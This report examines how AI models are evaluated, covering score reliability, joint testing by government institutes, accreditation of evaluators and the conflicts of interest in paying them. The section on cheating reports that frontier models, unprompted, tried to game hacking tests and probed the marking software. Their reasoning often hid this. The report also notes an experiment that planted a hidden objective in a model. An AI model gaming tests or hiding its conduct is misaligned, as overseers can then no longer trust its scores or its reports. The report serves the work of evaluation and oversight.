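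Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, so most scores have no independent check. Where several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

That last figure is less alarming than it looks because the 5-point threshold doesn't account for chance. If two evaluators ran the same test, each on a different set of 100 tasks, as in the example above, their scores would differ by more than 5 points nearly half the time. Many benchmarks have more than 100 tasks, so some of the disagreements are probably real, but nobody can tell which without the settings. Developers may also have published some of the missing settings in places the database doesn't collect from.

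### Models that cheat

A complete report can still be wrong if the model found a way around the test. CAISI considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built the task, in a way that makes the score invalid.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked for this attempted to cheat in some hacking exercises. Nobody had prompted them to. They searched for answers online, attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the marking software. The percentages come from AISI's chart, as given in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

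| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI counted attempts to cheat in these runs, including failed ones, although The Decoder writes that the models "cheated". AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated a published score. The true rate of attempts could be higher than the table shows, because AISI counted them with an AI monitor that may have missed some.

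The ranking is also less certain than it looks. If AISI ran each model about 475 times, the 1.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance, though the 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

CAISI searched its old logs for *successful* cheating. According to NIST, such cheating occurred in well under 1% of runs on each of two public benchmarks, but in at least 4.8% of runs on a hacking test that CAISI uses internally. Errors of this size would hardly change the score on most tests.

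They can matter much more when a few difficult tasks decide the result. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR treated cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
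| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the test can measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but readers should give it less weight than one based on METR's own test. Readers can judge this only because METR published all three numbers.

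A good report should explain how the evaluators searched the logs for cheating and how the score changes if they treat cheating differently. Evaluators can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated, because models in AISI's experiments described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning didn't reliably reveal it either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of cheating in 40% of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating.

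### Plans, logs and second opinions

Preregistration makes it harder for evaluators to choose the most convenient result. Suppose an evaluator runs the 100-program test five times, with new programs each time, and publishes only the best score. On average, this would overstate the model's success rate by almost 6 percentage points, even if every run was conducted honestly. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase protocol to prevent this. Evaluators settle their goals, design and project plan, and deposit the plan in a time-stamped repository. They then collect the data, analyse it and write a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

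Departures from a preregistered plan are often reasonable, for example when a task turns out to be broken. Recording them lets readers judge whether the evaluator dropped a task because it was faulty or because the model failed it. But preregistration doesn't fix a badly chosen test, and it seems to be rare. None of the benchmark records in *Evaluation Cards* linked to a preregistered plan.

Published logs let other people look for cheating and marking errors. They also reveal the questions, which risks contamination, so an evaluator may prefer to show full logs only to a second evaluator.

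A second evaluator can catch mistakes in an evaluation by replicating it with the same tasks and settings. They can also write new tasks of the same kind to find out whether the result holds beyond the original questions. Few evaluators do either, judging by how many results in the database come from a single party.

### When several laboratories test the same model

The international network of government institutes has run three joint exercises to compare methods. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

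On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the American institute got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The three teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text they let the model write while reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The gap was larger on a reading test that included questions with no answer, and it didn't come from a mistake. The model scored 73.3 in the British team's test, 77.5 in the Singaporean team's and 82.7 in the American team's. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The Americans spent more time on the prompt, gave more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step.

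Britain reported its score with a margin of ±0.4 points and America reported ±0.3, yet the scores were 9.4 points apart. Such margins cover chance variation within one setup, but not how much the score could change if someone else designed the prompt. A reader who saw only one of the three scores would have had far too much confidence in it.

The second exercise, in early 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

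The third exercise, later that year, tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two groups of tests. In the first, institutes tested in nine languages whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Two AI models graded the agents' behavior, and people checked the grades. One model disagreed with the people about 23% of the time, the other about 28%. In most languages the models were too lenient, so relying on them alone would have tended to make the agents look safer than they were.

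In the second group, which covered hacking, the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved by other routes, but the faults may have caused some of the failures. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, although AISI later found large gains from bigger budgets in another hacking exercise. Making the model's answers more random hurt one agent's performance and hardly affected the other's. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a setting with little effect on one model will have little effect on the next.

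Joint exercises are slow. In the first, experts from three institutes met weekly to test one model on old benchmarks. The third used few models and had limited statistical power. Joint exercises are better suited to finding faults in methods than to deciding quickly whether a new model is safe to release.

### Do models change faster than the methods?

Many evaluators think that they are falling behind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of their November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Earlier that year, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the model had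 nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure.

Harder tests are expensive to create. Having two people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks, to check how long the tasks really take, requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that this would cost more than a million dollars, not including the work of writing the tasks. New tests also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half could no longer distinguish well between models, and that the problem was worse among older benchmarks.

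But some of this comes from poor marking. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that many had stopped separating the best models because they reduced each run to a pass or a fail. On one programming benchmark, the top ten systems tied when the pass mark was the median human's performance, though their contest scores still separated them. In a new run of another benchmark, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on a quantity that pass/fail marking discarded. Evaluators could recover this information without writing new tasks.

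Better design helps too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that benchmarks curated by experts lasted longer, but keeping the test data private made no difference. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Tasks like this leave plenty of room for models to improve, but people have to mark them, which takes time and makes reliability a problem again.

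Rapid AI progress is a good explanation for tests that are too easy, but not for missing settings or standard errors, which a developer can publish on the same day as the score. Tests that are too easy weaken reassuring conclusions the most, because when a model solves nearly every task, the evaluator learns that it can do at least that much but learns very little about what it can't do.

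## Who should check and accredit the evaluators?

A hospital choosing an AI tool wants to know that someone competent has already checked the evaluator, because it won't recalculate the evaluator's standard errors or read its logs itself. In many industries an accreditor does this. Accreditors have begun to approve firms that certify how companies manage AI, but there is no established way to approve the people who audit frontier developers. Researchers, campaigners and accountants have each proposed a different body for the job.

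### How accreditation works

Suppose a laboratory called Fenwick tests whether attackers can trick chatbots into revealing customers' personal data. It wants accreditation so that buyers will trust its results.

Fenwick first needs a standard to meet. For test laboratories this is ISO/IEC 17025, which requires impartiality, competent staff and methods that the laboratory has shown to work. Fenwick then applies to an accreditor, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, for a defined scope, for example "testing English-language text chatbots for disclosure of personal data". That accreditation wouldn't cover testing a chatbot in Kiswahili or testing a model's hacking ability.

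The accreditor sends assessors to read Fenwick's procedures, interview its staff, trace some old results back to the logs and watch a test in progress. They also review Fenwick's results in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories examine the same sample and an organiser compares their answers. For AI, the organiser could train a chatbot to reveal an address whenever a user mentions a certain word, then see which laboratories detect this behaviour.

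Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A laboratory could therefore do well in a proficiency test and still miss the same fault when a client gives it less access.

If the assessors find problems, Fenwick has to fix them before the accreditor decides whether to accredit it. People who took no part in the assessment make that decision. After accrediting Fenwick, the accreditor keeps checking its work, a process called surveillance. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors themselves, allows no more than two years between visits and five years between full reassessments. If Fenwick's work gets worse, the accreditor can narrow, suspend or withdraw its accreditation. Fenwick could still sell tests without accreditation, unless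 a law or a customer requires it.

Accreditation can also count abroad. Accreditors evaluate one another, with no higher body overseeing them, and sign arrangements to treat each other's approvals as equivalent. A buyer in Singapore therefore has some reason to trust a laboratory that ANAB approved. Governments don't always accept foreign accreditation, however. American accreditation wouldn't by itself make Fenwick a notified body in the European Union, for example.

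### Which standard fits which job?

| Job | Standard for the body that does it | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | A laboratory measures how often a chatbot reveals personal data |
| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | An inspector examines a company's safeguards and judges whether they meet stated requirements |
| Product certification | ISO/IEC 17065 | A certifier confirms that one version of a hiring tool meets a published set of rules, and lets the vendor display its mark |
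| Certification of management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with 42006 for AI | A certifier confirms that a company manages its AI work as ISO/IEC 42001 requires |

Inspectors, who are covered by ISO/IEC 17020, rely more on professional judgement than laboratories do, so that standard suits questions that can't be answered with a single measurement. A product certifier often uses a laboratory's results and then makes its own certification decision. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of any kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for certifying AI management systems.

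An audit of a frontier developer would involve several of these jobs. The auditors might test a model's safeguards, inspect the security of its weights and review who can stop a release. Accreditation for one job would be little evidence that they could do the others.

These standards do contain useful rules on independence. Under 17021-1, a certifier can't sell advice on management systems, and someone who has advised a client should normally wait at least two years before auditing it. A similar rule for safeguards would stop a consultant from reviewing safeguards she designed a year earlier.

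### What a 42001 certificate leaves open

Most accreditation in AI so far concerns ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB granted its first accreditation for certifying companies under that standard in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba, which received its own in May 2025. O'Bannon (2026) reported Aprio's accreditation in July 2026, in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*.

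ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how companies manage AI. To meet it, a company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. The company also decides how much risk to accept.

Suppose two companies sell AI that suggests drug doses. The first allows up to 2% of a model's suggestions to be wrong, and releases a model that tests at 1.9%. The second company's limit is 0.1%. An auditor may question whether the first company thought hard enough about patients, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, so both companies can hold the same certificate even though the first company's tool is wrong about 20 times as often.

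The certificate also stays valid through several model releases, since it normally runs for three years, with an audit each year. At the pace Gomez and colleagues estimated, a frontier developer would release about ten major models in that time. This is partly a strength, because a good process for catching faults should help with all ten. But a buyer who wants to know how the tenth model behaves needs other evidence.

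The accounting firm KPMG already had a 42001 certificate when it sought a separate certification for one of its own products, an internal AI platform called aIQ Capture. KPMG (2026) announced that the platform went through more than 900 technical tests, covering risks including hallucinations, harmful content and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that the AI reads). It then earned certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

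A buyer learns much more about the product from tests like these, but 900 tests can easily miss rare faults. If an agent makes a particular mistake once in 1,000 uses, 900 tests aimed at that mistake alone would miss it about 41% of the time (0.999⁹⁰⁰). KPMG spread its tests over several kinds of fault, so fewer than 900 targeted each one.

### An oversight board modelled on the PCAOB

Until 2002, American accountants largely regulated themselves, and audit firms reviewed one another's work. Then the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues for independent assessment of AI and cites the example of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which was also consulting for Enron. A harsh audit could have led Enron to drop the firm as a consultant as well as an auditor.

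Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board writes auditing standards and inspects firms. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. It can fine a firm, bar an individual or cancel a firm's registration. The PCAOB is a private non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its standards and budget.

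Its inspectors review both the audits and the firms' procedures. They still find audits that lack enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, although Journal of Accountancy reports that such findings fell significantly in the 2025 inspections. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. This non-profit board would set standards and accredit and inspect auditors. It could also withdraw accreditation, impose fines or refer serious cases for enforcement. Government would have the final say on the standards. The board could pay more than government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. To stop one government or industry from taking it over, they suggest that several governments appoint and remove its members, and that many members come from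 outside both AI and auditing.

One proposal for inspecting auditors is to have a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access. This would show whether two competent people reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which can't be learned from an auditor's paperwork. It would also be expensive, and the developer would have to share confidential information with another team.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme alongside the board. Auditors would start with a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add specialties such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment. Organisations could earn accreditation by having qualified staff and quality controls. People without a credential could still do limited jobs such as technical analysis, so the programme could draw on academics, who have many of the right skills but little training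 in auditing.

The PCAOB gets much of its power from laws that require listed companies to have audits and allow only registered firms to do them. If Congress created an AI board without similar requirements, an auditor who lost her accreditation could keep working for developers willing to hire her. The PCAOB is also less protected from politics than its private status suggests, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to remove the board's members at will. Sharing appointments among several governments might help, but only if they could agree on the members.

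### Verifiers licensed by government

Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) would rely on a licence instead. In the version Fathom promotes, government sets the safety outcomes it wants, IVOs compete to check whether AI systems achieve them, and AI companies choose whether to take part. Companies that take part get a signal that customers trust and a clearer legal position.

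American lawmakers disagree about who should issue the licence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare the laws and bills. Besides California's scheme, they include:

- **Connecticut:** a law passed in May 2026 sets up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs. A company that passes a check can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case.
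- **Ohio:** a bill would have the attorney general license IVOs, which would choose the risks they assess. An IVO could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.
- **The Great American AI Act:** under this federal draft, CAISI would license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year.
- **The FRONTIER AI Act:** under this federal bill, IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers every six months.

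Kalkar and colleagues think these plans focus too much on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. They also want IVOs to check ordinary AI products where people use them. An IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms wouldn't automatically be approved to assess hacking ability, and its finding about one school's tutor wouldn't automatically apply to another school.

Their main principle is to separate powers. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI need checks, and a standards body sets requirements for those checks. Accredited certifiers examine individual evaluators. A "designation and oversight body" decides which organisations count as IVOs, inspects their work and can revoke their status. This body may be public or private, but it must not evaluate AI itself.

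The Great American AI Act would break that last rule. CAISI tests models itself, so an IVO that disagreed with a CAISI evaluation would be contradicting the office that controls the IVO's licence.

The oversight body would inspect evaluations much as the PCAOB inspects audits, choosing some at random, some because the stakes were high and some because of credible complaints. It would accept each evaluation, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An IVO that reached an unsupported conclusion would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense. An IVO with serious or repeated failures would get no new work while the body reviewed its status.

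Kalkar and colleagues also want proficiency tests that evaluators can't recognise, included in their routine work where possible. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching, so an ordinary exam shows evaluators' best work rather than their usual work. Faking a frontier developer convincingly would be difficult, but secretly testing how evaluators assess a chatbot seems feasible.

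The drawback is that the plan needs many new institutions. It also includes an arbitrator for disputes over access, panels of other IVOs for disputes over findings, and a fund administrator. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these bodies don't exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes combining accreditation and funding in one place. The bodies in Kalkar and colleagues' plan would all recruit from a small pool of people, many of whom work for frontier companies or have contracts with them. Chowdhury herself runs Humane Intelligence, an evaluation start-up that could become an IVO, although the paper's ban on selling advice to the companies an IVO evaluates would restrict its business.

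### Accountants and an insurer

A professional scheme is further along. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Journal of Accountancy reports that it is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

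The scheme combines the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 checks. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of AI agents, which testers repeat every quarter. Desai, whose firm Schellman audits companies against AIUC-1, considers the combination a promising step but warns that better methods can't make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence.

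AIUC's business covers certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents, according to Schellman. The insurance gives it a good reason to be strict, because it could have to pay when an agent it certified causes damage. But it also gains customers when more agents pass. AIUC updates its standard, AIUC-1, every quarter and appears to approve the auditors, as it did provisionally for Sensiba. Kalkar and colleagues want to keep these powers separate. An outsider would struggle to tell whether AIUC changed the standard because of new evidence or to increase sales.

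The accountants are subject to some discipline from outside AIUC, because a state can revoke the licence of a certified public accountant who does dishonest work. The groups behind the proposals also overlap more than their proposals suggest, since Brundage's many co-authors include two people from AIUC and one from Fathom.

### Who can strike an evaluator off?

| Design | Who sets the standard? | Who inspects evaluators? | Who can strike one off? |
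|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC accreditation (operating) | International committees of ISO and IEC | Accreditors such as ANAB and UKAS | The accreditor |
| Oversight board (proposed by Brundage and colleagues) | The board, with final approval from government | The board | The board |
| Licensed IVOs (as proposed by Kalkar and colleagues) | A separate standards body | The designation and oversight body | The designation and oversight body |
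| AICPA and AIUC (pilot) | AICPA for SOC 2 and AIUC for AIUC-1 | Other accounting firms review the accountants, and AIUC apparently approves AIUC-1 auditors | State boards can remove an accountant's licence, and AIUC could presumably withdraw its approval |

In a voluntary scheme, losing accreditation hurts an evaluator only if its customers care about accreditation. If the law reserves the work for accredited evaluators, one that loses its accreditation can no longer do that work. This is a stronger threat, but inspectors are also more reluctant to carry it out, especially if only four or five firms can do the work.

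The Illinois audit law requires a competent auditor but doesn't name anyone to decide who is competent, so the developer will make the first judgement when it chooses whom to hire.

### Should accreditation start now?

The first argument for starting accreditation now is that buyers need help choosing an evaluator. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, whose firm sells AI audits, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Large companies get around this by going to one of a few well-known evaluators, but a small hospital may not know who they are, and a good new evaluator may never be considered. Brown would build accreditation before any other part of the system.

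Laws and promises also create demand for auditors before anyone has checked them. The White House accord's six signatories are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and the Illinois duty starts a year later. If nobody sets a minimum standard for auditors by then, the first few contracts will effectively set one, and the developers will have written much of it.

The argument against accrediting evaluators now is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Brown himself describes the field as "still the Wild West", with no firm standard for what counts as sufficient testing. The CDT survey of proposals notes that it is difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An accreditor can confirm that a laboratory follows its method, but if the method is bad, accreditation only leads people to put more trust in bad results.

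Rules can also keep a weak test in use. Suppose an accreditor had approved a hacking test with a small token budget before AISI found how much a larger budget can improve performance. A laboratory that followed the approved method would have kept certifying models as less dangerous than they were. Brundage and colleagues worry that traditional standards take years to change, while AI changes within months. They also expect companies and auditors to optimize for whatever the rules measure, even after it stops reflecting the real risk.

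The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says that New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Accrediting the auditors wouldn't have fixed this, because even a competent auditor would have checked only what the law covered. The center lists eight factors that it thinks effective assessment requires, and warns that a badly designed system could miss the most serious risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies better than it protects the public.

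Finally, accreditation favors large firms. If it costs $50,000 a year in fees and staff time, a non-profit with 10 staff pays $5,000 per person, while a firm with 1,000 pays $50. Schellman, Sensiba and Aprio, three early entrants, are all accounting firms with established compliance businesses. Rules that suit them could exclude small groups that know much more about how models fail.

Supporters of early accreditation can answer most of these objections fairly well. Kalkar and colleagues would start with what an inspector can check today, such as expertise, quality control and conflicts of interest, and add requirements for methods once researchers have validated them. A small IVO could show quality control with detailed protocols and declarations of interest, without a compliance department. Britain's roadmap similarly starts with people.

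A narrow scope answers part of the objection about unsettled methods. An accreditor can check whether Fenwick finds planted leaks of personal data without a complete science of AI evaluation. Accreditors can also grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change a method without asking first, provided it validates the change and keeps records. This would have let the laboratory in the hacking example raise its budget as soon as AISI published.

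Provisional accreditation lets new evaluators begin work while the accreditor watches them, but it is riskier because evaluators can easily drop the word "provisionally" from their sales pages. An expiry date and a public list of what each evaluator still has to prove would make it safer.

None of these replies works for the hardest questions, such as whether a model would deceive its developer. No agreed test exists that evaluators could be accredited to run, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists, and an accreditor could at least check that they do.

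Accreditors should start now with independence, security, record-keeping and a few narrow tests, and leave the rest of the field open to people without accreditation. The history of 42001 suggests that this could happen quickly. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, and ANAB approved the first certifier nine months later, before the specialised rules in 42006 were final. Illinois developers have about 13 months before their first audits are due. By then, an accreditor could probably approve some auditors to check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, since that work depends mostly on records and interviews, but it could not responsibly approve them to judge whether the framework's tests would detect a dangerous model.

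## Who pays the evaluators, and how does that affect what they report?

A developer that hires an outside evaluator usually chooses the evaluator, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same people again. The evaluator therefore has a financial reason to please the developer. Non-profits that refuse fees avoid part of this problem, but they still need donors, access to models and skilled staff, and all three often come from the AI industry.

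### When does it pay to soften a report?

Softening a report doesn't have to mean lying. An evaluator can skip an awkward test, describe a serious weakness as an "area for improvement" or put the worst finding in an appendix. For an evaluator who cares only about money, this pays when:

(renewal chance after a good report − renewal chance after a bad one) × value of future work > chance of exposure × penalty

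Suppose a developer would rehire the evaluator 90% of the time after a favorable report and 50% of the time after a critical one, and the future work is worth $5 million. Suppose also that a softened report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator $20 million in fines and lost business. These figures and the variations in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Expected gain from softening | Expected cost |
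|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses the evaluator | (0.9 − 0.5) × $5m = $2m | 0.05 × $20m = $1m |
| Someone else assigns evaluators at random | 0 × $5m = $0 | $1m |
| The developer chooses, but the chance of exposure rises to 20% | $2m | 0.20 × $20m = $4m |

Assigning evaluators at random removes the gain from softening a report, because the developer can no longer reward a favorable report with more work. More checking leaves that gain unchanged but raises the evaluator's expected loss from being caught. With these figures, an evaluator no longer benefits from softening a report once the chance of exposure reaches 10%.

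Checking an evaluator's report exposes the evaluator only if the checker can recognise that the report is too soft. If a second evaluator repeats 20% of the work but recognises a soft result only half the time, the chance of exposure is 10% rather than 20%. Larger penalties also help less than the formula implies, because an evaluator with $3 million in the bank can't pay a $20 million penalty.

Most evaluators care about more than money, and some bias is unconscious. An auditor who has worked with a client for years may come to see things as the client does, and a threat of punishment won't correct a bias she hasn't noticed. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether changing the incentives works in practice.

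### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plants hire and pay the auditors, who send their readings to the state's regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

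Auditors had little to fear from filing false reports, although the existing rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report, but it thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, well below the estimated cost of collecting and analysing the samples, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

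The trial covered 473 plants. Of these, 240 went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
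- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants that had chosen their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely passed about 29% of readings, compared with about 5% at the plants with assigned auditors.

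Some firms audited plants that had hired them and, at the same time, plants the researchers had assigned to them. The same firm reported more pollution at its assigned plants, so the trial didn't simply attract more honest people. Average pollution at plants with assigned auditors also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cleaned up.

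Because each of these plants got all four changes, the trial can't show which one mattered most. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the fee rose by about 21,000 rupees, while starting to do the measurements properly would have cost an auditor about 26,000 more. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business even with some repeat visits.

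The reform didn't eliminate false reporting. At plants with assigned auditors, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the legal limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, have a similar conflict of interest because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating for a package of mortgages could go to another agency. Investors relied on those ratings, and many of the packages collapsed along with the housing market.

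The crisis alone doesn't prove that the fees caused the bad ratings, since the agencies may have misjudged house prices. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite provide better evidence. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency that both judged complex packages of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The two agencies may have used different methods, but that wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew with the amount of business at stake.

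Letting developers hire several evaluators and publish only the most favorable report can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is a borderline case, and each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of judging it safe. A developer that hires three evaluators has about a 66% chance of getting at least one favorable report to publish (1 − 0.7³).

### How far does this carry over to AI?

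Nobody seems to have run a trial like Gujarat's on AI evaluators, and there is no evidence that they invent results, as many of Gujarat's auditors apparently did. The incentives look similar, but Gujarat's remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, so a large gap between two readings is strong evidence that someone cheated. Two honest evaluators can easily get different scores from the same AI model, as the government institutes did in their first joint exercise. If a repeat test contradicts an evaluator's result, the evaluator can therefore plausibly attribute the difference to how the model was prompted.

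Gujarat also had many more auditors, with 42 firms auditing plants in the sample in the first year of the trial. Only a few organisations can assess whether a frontier model might escape its developer's control, so random assignment would soon send the same evaluator back to the same company. In this respect frontier AI is more like the ratings market, where a few agencies depended on a few large customers.

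Finally, the plants had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about 10% of them in the year before the trial. An accurate report on an AI model may change much less if nobody with power over the developer acts on it.

### Fees, tokens and donations

A fee is the most obvious tie between an evaluator and a developer. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But the same fee could be trivial to a large consulting firm and keep a small non-profit open, so a rule against financial dependence needs to limit the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one company.

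Many evaluators also get free use of the models, which companies otherwise sell by the token. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026). This is sensible because evaluators who paid for every request would have a reason to test less. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens worth millions of dollars are still payment.

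The objection is weak for tokens METR uses to test the company's own model, because providing them is like letting a safety inspector into a factory. It is stronger for tokens METR uses for its other research, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do without. An evaluator could help readers judge this by publishing the value of the tokens it received from each company and how it used them.

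Donations are METR's main source of income. It raised about $71 million in commitments in roughly the six months to August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, accepts them. In 2025 it got 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

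Transluce could lose almost a third of its income if a harsh report on Anthropic offended those donors, but they may want harsh reports. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage founded to campaign for audits, also has donors at leading AI companies. Brundage says they "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Transluce doesn't let staff evaluate a developer in which they or their spouses have a significant financial interest. Its reports also disclose donations from the developer's employees, though readers still can't tell how much to discount the findings.

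Ties to a competitor can create the opposite bias. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, the AEF-1 standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from doing the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

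### OpenAI and FrontierMath

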